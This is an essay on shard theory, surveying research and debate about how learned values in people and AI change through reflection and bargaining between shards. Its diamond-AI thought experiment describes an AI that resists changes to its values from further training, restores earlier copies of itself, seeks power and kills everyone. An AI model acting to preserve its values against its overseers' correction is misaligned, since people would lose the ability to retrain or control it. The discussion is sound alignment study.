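# Shard theory's account of reflective value change and its critics

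## What are shards, and what is it for a learned agent to reflect?

Shard theory is an account of how a learning system, whether a person or a trained neural network, comes to have values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who both work on AI alignment (the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people intend), began it in 2022. Their central idea is that a person or trained network has many learned influences on its decisions, which they call shards, rather than a single goal. Past rewards shaped these shards, and each is active only in some situations.

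*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner then worked, gives an everyday example. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward circuitry fires. The thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke, then become more likely to recur in similar situations. After enough smiles, the person has something like a friendship shard.

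People also examine their values and sometimes change them as a result. If values are a loose collection of influences, each tied to particular contexts, it is not obvious what examining them would involve or which of them would remain afterward.

### From reflex to plan

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which a signal called reward follows some of the learner's actions and changes the learner accordingly. Pope and Turner's standard example is a baby tasting juice. They assume that the baby's cortex starts out roughly random and that the genome supplies only simple reward circuits, such as one that fires at the taste of sugar. One day, largely by accident, the baby gets juice into its mouth. The sugar activates the circuit, and the brain strengthens the computations that were running just before.

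This strengthening step, credit assignment, could be very crude. David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* (2022) sketches a rule that reinforces whatever computations ran in the last thirty seconds and were not already running before that. This rule would also strengthen a lot of noise, such as a random twitch, but later rewards would not build on the twitch because it does not reliably lead to more sugar. Reaching for a visible juice pouch does lead to more sugar, so it grows stronger each time.

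The baby now has a reflex that fires only when a pouch is in view. Udell, whose example uses a lollipop instead, explains how reflexes combine. The baby cries for no particular reason, the lollipop comes close, the older reaching reflex fires, and the baby gets sugar. Credit assignment then strengthens the crying and the reaching together, and the pair covers situations that reaching alone did not.

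Meanwhile the baby is learning what the world is like, mostly by trying to predict it. It learns that a pouch still exists when it is out of sight, that juice comes from the fridge, and that adults can open the fridge. This body of concepts and predictions is its world model. Pope and Turner expect most shards to end up attached to concepts in the world model, so that an influence that began as a response to a patch of colour in the visual field comes to respond to the thought of juice. But, as Udell points out, no shard can respond to a concept that the network does not represent.

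In the last step, the child moves from reflexes to planning. An older child can consider going to the kitchen, staying with the blocks or pestering an aunt. The planner is the part of its cognition that proposes and compares such options, and shards influence it through what Pope and Turner call bidding. When the juice shard is active, it pushes for plans that end in juice according to the world model, and perhaps against plans that do not.

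"Bid" is a loose metaphor, since nothing in the child's head has to work out an offer. If remembering juice at the right moment has often tipped the child's planner towards the kitchen, reward has strengthened that pattern of recall, so it will happen again. Reward could not have strengthened a pattern that the child's brain never stumbled on. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher who wrote a critical summary of the theory in December 2022, could find no specific claims about what form the bids take, how much weight each shard has, or how the planner combines the bids into one action. This gap matters because any bargaining between shards would have to happen through these mechanisms.

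Some recent experimental work fits the outline. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that learned to seek goals with particular features, such as a colour or a shape, some in two stages. Agents trained on a wider variety of features later pursued more goals. When the second goal repeated a feature of the first, the agents' preference for that feature grew stronger and inhibited a preference for the new one. The order of rewards therefore mattered, as one would expect if early shards interfere with later ones. However, these scores measure the agents' preferences and do not identify a shard inside the network.

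### Why a learned value need not be a desire for reward

In the juice story, reward changed the baby's circuits so that they steer towards juice, but nothing in the story gives the baby a wish for reward. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope compared reward to a chisel because it shapes the values without being one of them. He made the same point about the scores a brain gives its own thoughts. People do not want brain surgery that would leave them utterly convinced that everything is fine, even though it would push those scores very high.

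Chan accepted that an agent trained on one narrow task can come to pursue any of the many things that correlate with reward there. But Chan argued that as the range of tasks widens, fewer things correlate with reward in all of them, so training favours agents that pursue some representation of reward itself. This objection is compatible with a more modest claim, that an agent shaped by reward need not value reward, though long and varied enough training might still lead it to.

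### Two rival pictures of an agent

Pope and Turner oppose the picture of an agent as having a utility function. A utility function ranks all possible worlds from worse to better and meets certain consistency conditions. For example, an agent might rank worlds purely by the number of diamonds in them. An agent with a utility function chooses whatever it expects to do best by that ranking, and it uses the same ranking in every situation.

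People often do not behave like this. Daniel Filan, host of AXRP, gave the example of a person who keeps Oreos out of reach because she knows she will eat them if they are near. Pope took the case as evidence for shards. If she had one fixed utility for eating Oreos and another for being fit, she would weigh them against each other, and hiding the packet from herself would be pointless. Hiding it makes sense if the shards active while she plans her week differ from those activated by the sight of an Oreo. The planning shards lead her to arrange her surroundings so that the others stay inactive.

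A defender of utility functions can reply that some function fits even this behaviour. Pope answered that some function fits everything, even a brick, so a fit is uninformative. He gave the example of a neural network, which researchers can rewrite as a procedure that minimises an "energy function" without changing its outputs. The energy function is about as hard to read as the network's raw weights, and it does not refer to anything in the network's world model. Pope conceded that advocates of utility functions would ask for a function over the world model instead, but he thought extracting an informative one would be extremely hard because it would require knowing which influences activate in which contexts.

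Pope treats shards and utility functions as competing accounts, but Udell thinks shards roughly approximate a utility function. A complete ordering of possible worlds is far too big for a brain to store, so Udell regards shards as the form that a utility function takes in a limited, trained agent, with each shard as one term of it. This matters for reflection because, on Udell's view, an agent that thought about itself for long enough might keep improving the approximation until it was, for practical purposes, a maximiser.

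In the other rival picture, the agent is a committee of smaller agents, each rational and with its own utility function, and some rule combines their preferences. Pope and Turner meant shards to be simpler than that. Many shards are inactive most of the time. By default they do no planning of their own and only repeat behaviours that reward has strengthened, and Turner doubts that even the most advanced ones have their own world models. He and Pope guessed that most shards optimise only in the sense that a thermostat does.

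Udell, on the other hand, describes large shards that are clever enough to scheme against one another, and he treats them as negotiators. The two descriptions are compatible if shards range from reflexes up to something close to an agent. But negotiation requires clever shards, and the examples that make shards easy to believe in, juice and lollipops, involve simple ones. Pope was wary of filling in the details, and when Filan asked him whether the same shard can both suggest plans and judge them, he said he had no evidence on which to base an opinion.

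### Reflection as one more context

An agent reflects when it reasons about its own values and decision-making in a way that could change them. For example, a man who has always eaten meat is reflecting when he asks himself whether he ought to care about animals.

For Pope, philosophical reflection is another context that activates its own set of shards. The agent therefore examines its values with the same sort of learned machinery that it is examining, not from a standpoint outside them. Choosing a dish from a menu activates quick influences that stay close to the senses, while asking whether a way of thinking will make you the person you want to be activates slower, more abstract ones. Shards can also respond to the agent's own state of mind and influence what it thinks next, as when someone notices that her thoughts about a colleague have turned rude and steers them elsewhere.

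It is less clear how far the abstract shards can govern the others. Filan, a vegan, pointed out that his abstract conclusions do control what he orders when the menu is in front of him. Pope conceded that this happens but called it unusual.

An endorsed value is one that the agent would keep after reflecting on it, unlike an urge that merely influences it. The woman who hides the Oreos endorses her concern for fitness but not her craving. A terminal value is something the agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental value is something it wants only as a means. She might want health for itself and a gym membership only for the sake of health. Value drift is a change in an agent's values that its current values would not choose. Udell's example is a student who tries to avoid such drift by turning down the best law school on offer, because he dislikes his own egotism and expects the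 school to feed it.

Finally, an agent is reflectively stable if, on reflection, it does not want to change its values any further. An example is someone who has thought everything through and would refuse a pill that altered any of her values even slightly. A reflectively stable agent need not have kept its original values, and its earlier self might have found its current ones unrecognisable.

### How firm the theory is

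Shard theory is a research programme, and Udell, one of its proponents, wrote in August 2022 that it would probably not succeed. He also said that it did not explain how people get better with age at seeing which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes years later and with no fresh reward or punishment. The hard-wired reward circuits should have no access to this improved understanding, so it is unclear what provides the reinforcement. This gap matters because learning from one's mistakes by thinking about them is central to reflection. Geoffrey Miller, who is outside the group, objected in October 2022 that many human values are highly heritable, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that each person learns them from scratch.

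Chan noted in December 2022 that shard theory had no very precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding the shards in a given agent. Turner agreed that the theory needed more precision and gave this as his reason for studying the internals of a maze-solving network. A later proposal would collect the many small changes that reinforcement learning makes to a network's parameters and use a second network to look for a limited set of recurring directions among them. Each direction would count as a shard. The proposal came with doubts about whether the method would need too much computation and whether so few directions could reproduce the changes.

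No definition has won general agreement since. LessWrong's wiki entry *Shard Theory*, last edited in January 2026, still defines shards only informally, as computations in a neural network that activate in certain contexts and steer behaviour. That definition is adequate for discussing the juice example. It is less adequate for claiming that a trained value survived reflection, because that requires identifying the same value before and after, which for now mostly means judging by behaviour.

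People nonetheless still use the theory, and language models that write out their reasoning have given them a reason to revisit it. In *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, a discussion on the same site, one contributor says the theory describes the decisions of current language models fairly well. The contributor expects it to stop doing so as models become more intelligent and reflect more, because by default they would become maximisers or start to pursue reward.

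Shard theorists expect an agent's shards to steer its reflection, so that the values it ends up endorsing are still recognisably the ones it learned in training. Their critics expect the agent to end up controlled by a single drive, such as the pursuit of power, or by an abstract principle that takes priority over its other values. Chan lists the claim that the more agentic shards will eventually seize power as one of shard theory's own theses.

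## How does shard theory say reflection changes values?

In 2022 Pope and Turner each described what happens when an agent made of shards thinks about its own values. Pope considers a person deciding whether to adopt a new moral principle, while Turner considers an AI that learns to care about diamonds and later becomes able to rewrite itself. In both accounts, the agent's existing shards determine which changes it accepts. Both authors therefore expect its final values to resemble its earlier ones, though they expect reflection to lead to different outcomes.

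Both use the language of bargaining, in which shards agree, refuse and make concessions. Most of this is shorthand. A shard opposes a change if it makes the planner less likely to choose that change when the agent considers it.

### Letting a new value in

Pope first considered why a learned agent would need to reflect. He imagined a network with three layers, trained with rewards for manipulating people, solving mathematics problems and helping people. In his example, each layer handles only one of these tasks and credit assignment is perfect, so a reward for helping someone changes only the layer that did the helping. Rewards for manipulation never change that layer, so nothing trains it to value manipulation. The network's behaviour is then a compromise between parts with different values.

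Real networks do not divide up so neatly, and real credit assignment is noisy, but Pope expected the conclusion to hold for any system trained on varied rewards in a complicated world. Such a system would have internal conflicts and, much like people, be unsure of its own values. It would need some way to settle those conflicts, which he called value reflection. He used "moral philosophy" for a separate process that determines whether the agent's current shards will allow a new shard to form, and on what terms.

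His example is someone choosing a charity. Her existing shards cover ordinary moral life, such as not stealing and not killing, and are of little use here because none of the charities on her list steals or kills. She needs a value that can distinguish between the charities, and she considers classical utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total happiness. It suits the task well because she can use it to compare how much good each donation would do and give where it would do the most.

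But utilitarianism has an answer for every decision, including the ones her old shards already handle. Suppose she could take money from a rich employer without being caught and send it to a clinic. The utilitarian calculation might favour the theft. If she adopted the principle without limits, it would start to govern her decisions about stealing, and the shard that had kept her honest would lose its influence over them. Pope claims that the old shards resist this for instrumental reasons, because a shard that no longer influences decisions can no longer bring about what it used to.

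The agent then goes through situations that its old shards already handle and looks for conflicts, where the utilitarian shard gives a very different answer. The stolen donation is one such case. To resolve a conflict, the agent could modify the new principle, perhaps by counting theft as a harm whatever the money pays for, or confine the principle to the new domain, so that it governs only charitable giving. If neither repair works, the agent rejects the principle. If one does, it looks for the next conflict. In Pope's terms, the old shards allow the new one to exist, and in exchange the new one conforms to them, or at least does not conflict with them too badly.

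Pope's procedure resembles what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, in which a person revises general principles, judgments about particular cases, or both until they fit together. But all the repairs Pope lists are changes to the new utilitarian shard. People sometimes give up an old habit because it conflicts with a new principle, as Filan did when he became a vegan. Pope's procedure would need a further step to cover such cases, and that step would reduce the protection it gives to old values.

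The procedure also protects old values only in the domains they already cover, leaving a new value largely unconstrained elsewhere. The donor might remain perfectly honest in her private life while utilitarianism determines where all her money goes. This matters little for someone whose circumstances hardly change. But an agent that keeps entering unfamiliar situations could end up basing most of its decisions on new values, even though each of them had stayed within the limits the procedure set.

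Turner discussed a real-life version of the charity case in the comments on his *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). It concerned people who join effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out with evidence and calculation how to do the most good. A commenter had asked whether these people had found a better way to help or had argued themselves out of things they once rightly thought were helpful.

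Turner thought either could happen. A woman's shards for empathy, fairness, cooperation and helping those around her might together produce a new shard for helping people far away. In that case, she had favoured her neighbours only because she had never thought the matter through. Alternatively, social pressure might have reshaped her into someone who endorses helping distant strangers. He also thought many people in the movement suppress parts of themselves that lack a sophisticated argument, and he asked why anyone should have to justify a value such as taking time to relax.

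In both of Turner's cases the woman ends up endorsing the same value, but her earlier values led her to it only in the first. So sincerely endorsing a value after reflection is not by itself evidence that the value grew out of the person's earlier ones.

### How an agent comes to guard its values

Turner wanted to know whether he could tell a plausible story in which simple training methods produce an AI that cares about diamonds while it is stupid and still cares about them once it is smart. He used diamonds as a stand-in for human values because they are much easier to specify. Because diamonds were only a stand-in, he did not mind that the AI in his story kills everyone, as long as it kept caring about diamonds. He said he was making up the details and that many would prove wrong.

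The AI first learns about the world by predicting data and imitating people, including people who walk towards diamonds because they want them. Its trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching other things, such as a sapphire or a shiny white object. This is meant to create a shard tied to the AI's concept of a diamond rather than to shininess in general. The trainers then set harder tasks, including mazes and chess games, and each success brings the AI near a diamond. Many other shards also form, but the diamond shard grows strongest because diamonds are present at every reward.

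The trainers also have the AI choose between two diamonds for certain, which earns a negative reward, and a 50 per cent chance of five diamonds, which earns a positive one. The gamble yields 2.5 diamonds on average, so this training pushes the AI towards choosing whatever yields the most diamonds in expectation, at least in situations that resemble such gambles.

In Turner's story, the AI begins to reflect without being trained to, because it is still learning to predict what it will observe, and what it observes depends partly on what it does. He illustrated this with a person who wants pretzels only when a bag of them is close by. If she plans to leave the house and will pass the bag on her way out, she might wrongly predict that she will leave without eating any, unless she knows that seeing the bag activates her pretzel shard. To predict its own future, an agent therefore has to learn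 which situations activate which of its shards. Later, it learns in the same way how further training would change its shards.

From then on, it can protect its values through ordinary planning. Suppose the AI considers a plan that would leave it caring less about diamonds. Its world model predicts that the AI would then make fewer diamonds. The diamond shard already pushes against plans that lead to fewer diamonds, so it pushes against this one. The AI needs no separate drive to preserve itself or its values, as long as it cares about diamonds and can foresee what the change would do.

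An agent can direct its own thinking in the same way, because its shards influence what it decides to think about next, just as they influence its other decisions. Critics had asked why the AI would not look for something that activated its diamond shard more strongly than any real diamond could, such as an imaginary object. Turner compared this to a person who values spending time with friends. She could search for whatever thought would make her feel most strongly that she was with them. But she can predict that the search would end in a daydream, with no friends present, so the same value that makes her want their company makes her uninterested in searching.

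Turner described several ways this could go wrong. More training could weaken the diamond shard, and a new environment could activate different shards from those previously in charge. One group of shards could also try to take control by having the AI rewrite itself, which he called an "internal coup". The main danger in his story is a power-seeking shard, which training keeps strengthening. The AI responds with precautions, such as restoring an earlier copy of itself if it detects value drift.

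### The values handshake

By this stage the AI can modify itself safely, but its shards still interfere with one another. The diamond shard is made up of several smaller influences called subshards. One pushes the AI to acquire diamonds and is active in most situations. Another pushes it to look at diamonds and is active only when some are nearby. The AI also has shards for power, reward and games, and a weaker one for human approval.

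Suppose there are some diamonds near the AI, and it also has a brief opportunity to acquire 100 more somewhere else. The nearby diamonds activate the subshard for looking at diamonds, so the AI goes to look at them, and the opportunity passes before it has finished. If it had acquired the 100 first, it could still have looked at the nearby diamonds afterwards.

The second order is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. The acquiring subshard gains 100 diamonds, and the looking subshard still gets its look. An AI that understands its own shards can see that it will keep making this mistake as long as it lets whichever subshard is active control its behavior. It can therefore adopt a policy of collecting first and looking later in all such situations. Turner calls this kind of agreement among an agent's shards a values handshake.

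One assumption in the example is that the nearby diamonds will still be there when the AI gets back. If they won't be, the AI can't satisfy both subshards. Turner gave no worked-out rule for such conflicts, though he guessed that each shard's share of the outcome would be roughly proportional to its strength, and that a very weak shard might get nothing.

The other assumption is that the looking subshard is indifferent to the delay. Turner lists "seconds-seeing-diamonds" among the quantities that the AI's main subshards care about. If the subshard cares about the total, it can accept a delay, because seconds later count as much as seconds now. But the subshard presumably began as a reflex that turned the AI towards any diamond in view. A reflex does not track a total, so the prospect of a longer look tomorrow would not affect it. For the handshake to work, training must already have turned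 the reflex into something that responds to predictions about the future. Turner restricts the agreement to the AI's most powerful and reflective subshards, which are the most likely to have changed in this way.

In the story, the AI resolves these conflicts one by one until its shards have merged into a single utility function that applies in every situation and that it does not want to change. A simple version would be a weighted sum of diamonds acquired, seconds spent near diamonds, seconds spent looking at them, power gained and games won. In the example of the 100 remote diamonds, the weights don't matter because fetching first does at least as well on every term.

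The final AI therefore makes a great many diamonds without being a pure diamond maximiser. Turner stressed this in a note added in December 2022. He thought it would be extremely hard and unnatural for a learned agent to settle, through reflection, on maximising one simple quantity. Diamonds dominate in his story because the subshards that pursued them most aggressively had also won the most reward, which gave them the most influence when the AI settled its final values.

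### The continuity claim as an argument

Both accounts support the continuity claim, that the values an agent endorses after reflection remain recognisably its trained ones. The argument they share has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent's existing shards steer its reflection.
2. Those shards oppose changes that would take away their influence.
3. So the values that emerge from reflection reflect the shards that were active while the agent was reflecting.

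If reflection is one more context that activates shards, as Pope holds, then the first premise is hard to deny, because the agent has nothing else to steer its thinking with. But an agent can steer a line of thought without controlling where it ends. Someone might take up moral philosophy because she cares about her friends, then encounter an argument that friends deserve no special treatment. If she finds it convincing, her concern for her friends will have led her to a conclusion that undermines that concern. Turner's agent avoids such lines of thought if it can see where they lead, but people usually start thinking about a question because they do not know the answer.

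The second premise requires more. The world model has to predict the change and describe its result in terms that the shard responds to, such as fewer diamonds, and the shard has to be active while the agent is considering the change. A diamond shard that meets these conditions will defend itself, but a shard that works like a thermostat will not. Turner left the matter open even for diamonds. He asked how to ensure that the diamond shard connects with the AI's model of itself well enough to stop other shards from removing it, and he thought that answering this would probably take a better theory of how values form.

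People also don't defend every feature of their minds. On AXRP, Pope gave the example of a pill that would improve a programmer's JavaScript until it was better than her Python. She wouldn't object to taking it, but she would object to a change that stopped her from being a good person. Pope attributed the difference partly to the values that other people encourage us to have and partly to people's learned preferences about their own preferences. He thought that when people examine these preferences in light of one another, they find that they want to keep some parts of how they plan more than others. The second premise therefore applies best to values that other values already support.

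The conclusion is also limited to the shards that are active during reflection. Turner described a man who is kind everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. If he thinks about this while he is somewhere else, and knows how the house affects him, he will avoid it and try to get rid of the anger. This is a good result, and the theory explains it well. But the anger doesn't influence his plans because it is inactive when he makes them, and a decent impulse that was inactive then would have no influence either.

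Gradual change is another difficulty. An agent might approve a long series of small changes, each acceptable to its values at the time, and end up with values it would have rejected at the start. No single step would count as value drift. Turner's mechanism would prevent this only if the agent could foresee at the start where the series would lead.

### A lasting spread or a single function

In 2022, Pope described a value as a spread of slightly different versions. When a person asks herself what she values, she samples one version from the spread, and she may get another if she asks again. Pope did not expect reflection to uncover one correct version. He wrote that looking for one is a mistake, like supposing that a bell curve contains a hidden number that captures the whole curve. On this view, a woman who concludes on Monday that loyalty requires her to lend her brother money, and on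 Friday that it does not, was not necessarily wrong on either day.

If a value is a spread rather than a single true form, it can survive without staying exactly the same, as long as the later spread overlaps heavily with the earlier one. This makes the continuity claim easier to satisfy but harder to test, because someone has to decide how much overlap is enough.

Pope's view was once closer to Turner's. He told AXRP in June 2023 that he used to think an agent's shards would make every trade that benefited them. They would also take out every useful kind of insurance, presumably by giving up some influence in one situation in return for a guarantee in another. By then he thought this would take far too much computation. To weight each shard properly, the agent would have to predict the situations it would face and work out which shards would be active in each. The number of possible situations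 grows exponentially. If they differed in only 40 yes-or-no features, there would be about a trillion. And if the agent predicted those situations wrongly, it would give its shards the wrong weights.

Pope's second reason for doubt was that the brain's learned judgments are too fragile to maximise. He compared them to a program trained on only 200 positive and negative examples to recognise positive sentiment in text. The program can help steer a language model towards cheerful writing, but the highest-scoring of all possible sentences would probably be nonsense. An agent that took its shards' reactions as a utility function and maximised them would run the same risk. He therefore expected human values to keep looking like "negotiated coalitions" rather than one final objective.

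Turner continued to expect shard-based agents to end up with a utility function, but he later gave this less importance. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on decision theory and AI alignment, asked him whether a shard-based agent would eventually turn into something like a maximiser of a single utility function. Turner agreed that many kinds of shard-based mind would, but he considered this a mild claim.

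Turner asked Dai to imagine an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds. Its dog shard makes it daydream about dogs at work, so it does its job badly and ends up with fewer dogs and fewer diamonds. A policy that stopped the daydreaming would serve both shards better, and over time the agent would adopt one. But Turner did not think the agent would adopt a utility function with absurd results. If it could foresee that some function would have it fill the universe with tiny, barely recognisable dogs and diamonds, its present shards would lead it to reject that function. In his view, the utility function is a tool the agent makes to serve the values it already has.

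This brings Turner closer to Pope than the talk of maximisers suggests. He regarded the function as a rule of thumb for situations the agent expects to meet, and thought that working out a policy for strange ones would waste computation. That largely answers Pope's objection about the computation required, though a rule of thumb gives the agent less guidance when something strange does happen.

Dai was not satisfied. He argued that the best way for two shards to be sure they would never obstruct each other again would be to adopt a full utility function that covered every case. He also pointed out that individual shards may not be very smart, so they could choose badly. Turner's safeguard works only against results the agent can foresee, and the agent would not have foreseen the kind of mistake Dai had in mind.

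Such a mistake would do more lasting damage in Turner's version, where the handshake includes only the shards active at the time and the agent then settles on a utility function it does not want to revise. A value that was inactive at that moment, or that the agent misunderstood, may never get another chance to influence the agent. If Pope is right that the coalition never fully settles, a value with no influence now can still affect what the agent does later, when a different situation activates it.

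## Can learned circuits bargain with one another?

Turner's values handshake and Pope's "negotiated coalitions" both draw on how people reach agreements. If your flatmate offers to cook on weekdays if you cook at weekends, you have to understand the offer, predict how your week would go if you accepted, and then cook on Saturday. A shard that works like a thermostat can't do any of this. So for a handshake to happen, either some shards must become far more capable or another part of the agent must bargain for them.

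### What one shard can know about another

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argued in *Value Formation* that shards would not be legible to one another. Ruthenis starts with an agent made of simple heuristics, each of which promotes an action based on part of the world model, and asks what training would lead them to share. They would come to share the world model, because a circuit that detects cats has information that helps predict mice. They would also share a channel that registers how strongly each heuristic is activated, because without it, heuristics that promote incompatible actions would keep spoiling each other's results.

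Ruthenis found no reason for training to go further. The channel carries how strongly a heuristic is activated, but not what the heuristic does or why. The strengths need not be on the same scale. One heuristic's might range from 0 to 10 and another's from 30 to 500, so the first would always lose to the second.

In an exchange with Turner about the post, Ruthenis said that training can wire shards together, so that one always fires with another or always suppresses it. The result may look like an alliance, but only further training can change it. Ruthenis ruled out alliances formed at run time, in which shards examine each other's incentives and trade favours. Suppose a student's study shard has always suppressed her urge to phone her friends, and she then moves to a country where her friends are awake only while she studies. On Ruthenis's view, the two shards cannot negotiate a new arrangement,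 so the old suppression continues until experience retrains it.

Turner had suggested that an agent would learn about its own shards by learning to predict itself, as in his pretzel example. He also thought shards would have a lot in common, because they all take in states of the world model and put out actions, and because a network under pressure to be simple would not contain five separate circuits for working out whether the agent can reach the other side of the room.

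Ruthenis replied that this was a different process from shards becoming legible. An agent that expects to stop for pretzels has learned about its pretzel shard by watching what the shard does, but it cannot look inside the shard and find the part that represents the shard's aim. A common format for inputs and outputs does not help with that, and any machinery that two shards share would be as idiosyncratic as the rest of them.

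Ruthenis is probably right that the shards cannot read one another, but a handshake may not need them to. A mediator can settle a dispute between two people who never speak, as long as she knows how each of them reacts to various proposals. The planner could mediate between shards in the same way, and Ruthenis expects it to study them by simulating hypothetical situations and recording how they respond. The AI in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* has even better evidence because it can read and edit its own weights, log its activations and test changes on a sandboxed copy of itself. It could therefore examine the inside of a shard in a way that no person can.

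The same post describes planning in a way that suggests what an offer might amount to. A plan starts as a stub, such as staying in one's room. The agent changes the stub to going to the kitchen, then adds further steps, and after each change the world model predicts what would follow. In Turner's account, the diamond shard modifies these stubs so that they lead to more diamonds. If several shards can do this, they could keep revising a draft plan until no active shard pushes strongly against it. No shard would need a model of the others, because each would respond only to the draft.

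This makes a modest kind of bargaining believable even for fairly simple shards, but it leaves them poorly protected. In an admittedly unrealistic example from Ruthenis, an AI has a powerful shard for valuing people, which happens not to react to plans in which someone's thumb is torn off, and a weaker sadistic shard that favors such plans. A planner trying to satisfy both would settle on values that permit tearing off thumbs. A person in the stronger shard's position would object to those values, but the shard doesn't react to that part of them.

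Turner could not see why a shard that values people would ever bid for plans that harm them. In Ruthenis's example, the shard only has to fail to bid against such plans. Turner's other objection is harder to answer. He saw no reason why the planner should be in charge of interpreting the shards, when shards that had become general enough might direct the planner instead. Ruthenis answered that training would favour planners that work out what the shards are for and then pursue it, a process Ruthenis calls value compilation.

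### From reflexes to negotiators

Turner's objection depends on some shards becoming general enough to direct a planner, and shard theory barely explains how they would. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, complained that shard theory was "not a theory, or even a hypothesis". He thought it mostly restated a common assumption among machine-learning researchers that a neural network is a collection of heuristics.

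Ngo thought that in a better version, heuristics could combine into larger units, and those into larger ones again, with each level more goal-directed than the one below. He noted that the idea was old and that Marvin Minsky had used it in *Society of Mind*. Pope and Turner came close to it when they wrote that shards are made of subshards, but they also insisted that shards are not full subagents. Ngo thought they were so determined to reject the picture of a rational maximiser that they ignored the most interesting question about shards, namely how rational agents emerge from collections of them.

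Another commenter was less negative and considered shard theory an improvement on earlier models, but still found "a big hole in the middle". The theory starts with reflexes, such as approaching a nearby diamond, and ends with parties that have their own beliefs and desires and negotiate with one another. Researchers already knew that an AI might begin as a crude bag of heuristics and end as a rational agent, but they didn't know what happened in between. The commenter argued that shard theory left the same gap within the agent, between the reflexes and the negotiating parties.

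Turner largely accepted this. He agreed that there was a substantial gap but denied ignoring the question, pointing to the diamond story and his discussion with Wei Dai. He had been working on pseudocode for how an agent made of shards might plan reflectively. He wrote that he had burned out before getting past the introductory material, partly because people kept telling him that everyone already knew it. He had also come to think it was more urgent to check whether real networks contain several situational shards at all, and had turned to experiments.

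The gap matters more because a collection of competent shards does not automatically make a competent agent. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) gives a simple example, in which the combined goal is to reach a large piece of cheese and pick up two small ones along the way. Averaging the rational behaviours for the two component goals does not produce rational behaviour for the combined goal. Similarly, someone who wants to visit the chemist to the east and the bank to the west will reach neither by walking in the average direction. To serve both goals, something has to represent them together and plan for the pair.

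Ngo's own proposal, in *Coalitional agency*, treats an agent's goals as subagents that know their situation and look after their own interests. They bargain with one another and with a further goal of making the agent's goals more systematic. The result depends heavily on history. An unintelligent subagent can keep much of its influence over far cleverer ones if it gained that influence early, much as Ngo's childhood goals still affect what he does.

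Ngo presented this proposal as speculative in 2024 and acknowledged its weakest assumption, that subagents are aware of their situation. He found this plausible for a subagent corresponding to a broad worldview, but less and less plausible for lower-level ones. His proposal therefore describes bargaining among sophisticated subagents without explaining how simpler shards could develop into them. A shard for juice or pretzels would not qualify as a member of the coalition, and could be represented only through a larger subagent that grew out of it or cares about it.

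He also asked what would make the subagents keep their agreements. Consider a student who plans to study until nine and then go out. At nine the exam is still close, so her study shard pushes for another hour. The shard for company has already let her work all evening, so it has nothing left to withhold. Ngo described the same problem on a larger scale. Later versions of an agent would be under great pressure to break earlier versions' commitments, especially mistaken and burdensome ones. The earlier versions would usually not be intelligent enough to predict whether the later ones would comply.

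His tentative solution is self-trust. If I break the promises my past self made, I have little reason to expect my future self to keep mine, and I lose a great deal if I can't rely on myself. But this reasoning requires an agent that can think about its past and future selves. The student can do that, but her study shard probably can't. An AI that can rewrite itself could more simply change its own circuits so that the agreed policy runs without anyone having to keep a promise. Turner's handshake relies on this kind of self-modification.

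### Dividing ten units

Even if two shards can bargain and something holds them to the agreement, they still need a rule for deciding what each gets, and different rules give very different answers.

Suppose the shards divide 10 units of some resource, such as hours of free time. The first gets *x* units and the second gets 10 − *x*. The first shard's utility is *x*, so every unit is worth the same to it. The second shard's utility is √(10 − *x*), so each extra unit adds less than the one before. One unit gives it a utility of 1, but it needs four units to reach 2 and nine to reach 3.

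In 1950 the mathematician John Nash listed conditions a reasonable bargain should meet. The parties should not settle for an outcome if another would be better for one of them and no worse for the other. Parties in identical positions should do equally well. Rescaling either party's utility should make no difference, and neither should removing an option they would not have chosen anyway. Nash proved that only one rule meets all these conditions. It picks the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks, where a party's fallback is the utility it would have without a deal.

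If both fallbacks are zero, the rule maximises *x*√(10 − *x*). The same *x* maximises the square, 10*x*² − *x*³, whose slope is 20*x* − 3*x*². The slope is zero at *x* = 20/3, so the first shard gets about 6.67 units. Starting from an equal split, moving one unit to the first shard would raise its utility by 20 per cent and lower the second's by only about 11 per cent, so the product would increase.

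Now suppose the first shard would have a utility of 4 without a deal, while the second would still have nothing. The rule then maximises (*x* − 4)√(10 − *x*). The square of this expression has derivative (*x* − 4)(24 − 3*x*), so the maximum is at *x* = 8. The first shard gains another 1.33 units from its better fallback, although neither shard's utility function has changed.

A different rule is to maximise the sum of the utilities, *x* + √(10 − *x*). Each extra unit adds 1 to the first shard's utility. The second shard's utility rises at a rate of 1/(2√(10 − *x*)) per unit, which is greater than 1 only until that shard has a quarter of a unit. The first shard therefore gets the other 9.75 units.

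| Rule | Quantity maximised | First shard's units | Second shard's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, both fallbacks zero | *x*√(10 − *x*) | 6.67 | 3.33 |
| Nash, first shard's fallback 4 | (*x* − 4)√(10 − *x*) | 8 | 2 |
| Plain sum | *x* + √(10 − *x*) | 9.75 | 0.25 |

For shards, the fallback is presumably continued competition, so a shard that already wins most conflicts would get more from any agreement to end them. Outside pressure can also change fallbacks. Ngo suggested that a subagent whose values match those of the humans overseeing an AI might gain influence because it could warn those humans about the other subagents, even if it never did.

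Maximising the plain sum ignores fallbacks, but the result depends on the scale of each shard's utility. If the second shard's utility were six times as large for every outcome, maximising the sum would give it nine units and leave the first shard with one. Nash's rule would still give the first shard 6.67 units, because multiplying one factor by six does not move the maximum of the product. Sensitivity to scale is a serious problem for any planner that just adds up activation strengths. As Ruthenis noted, nothing puts those strengths on a common scale, so an accident of training could determine the outcome.

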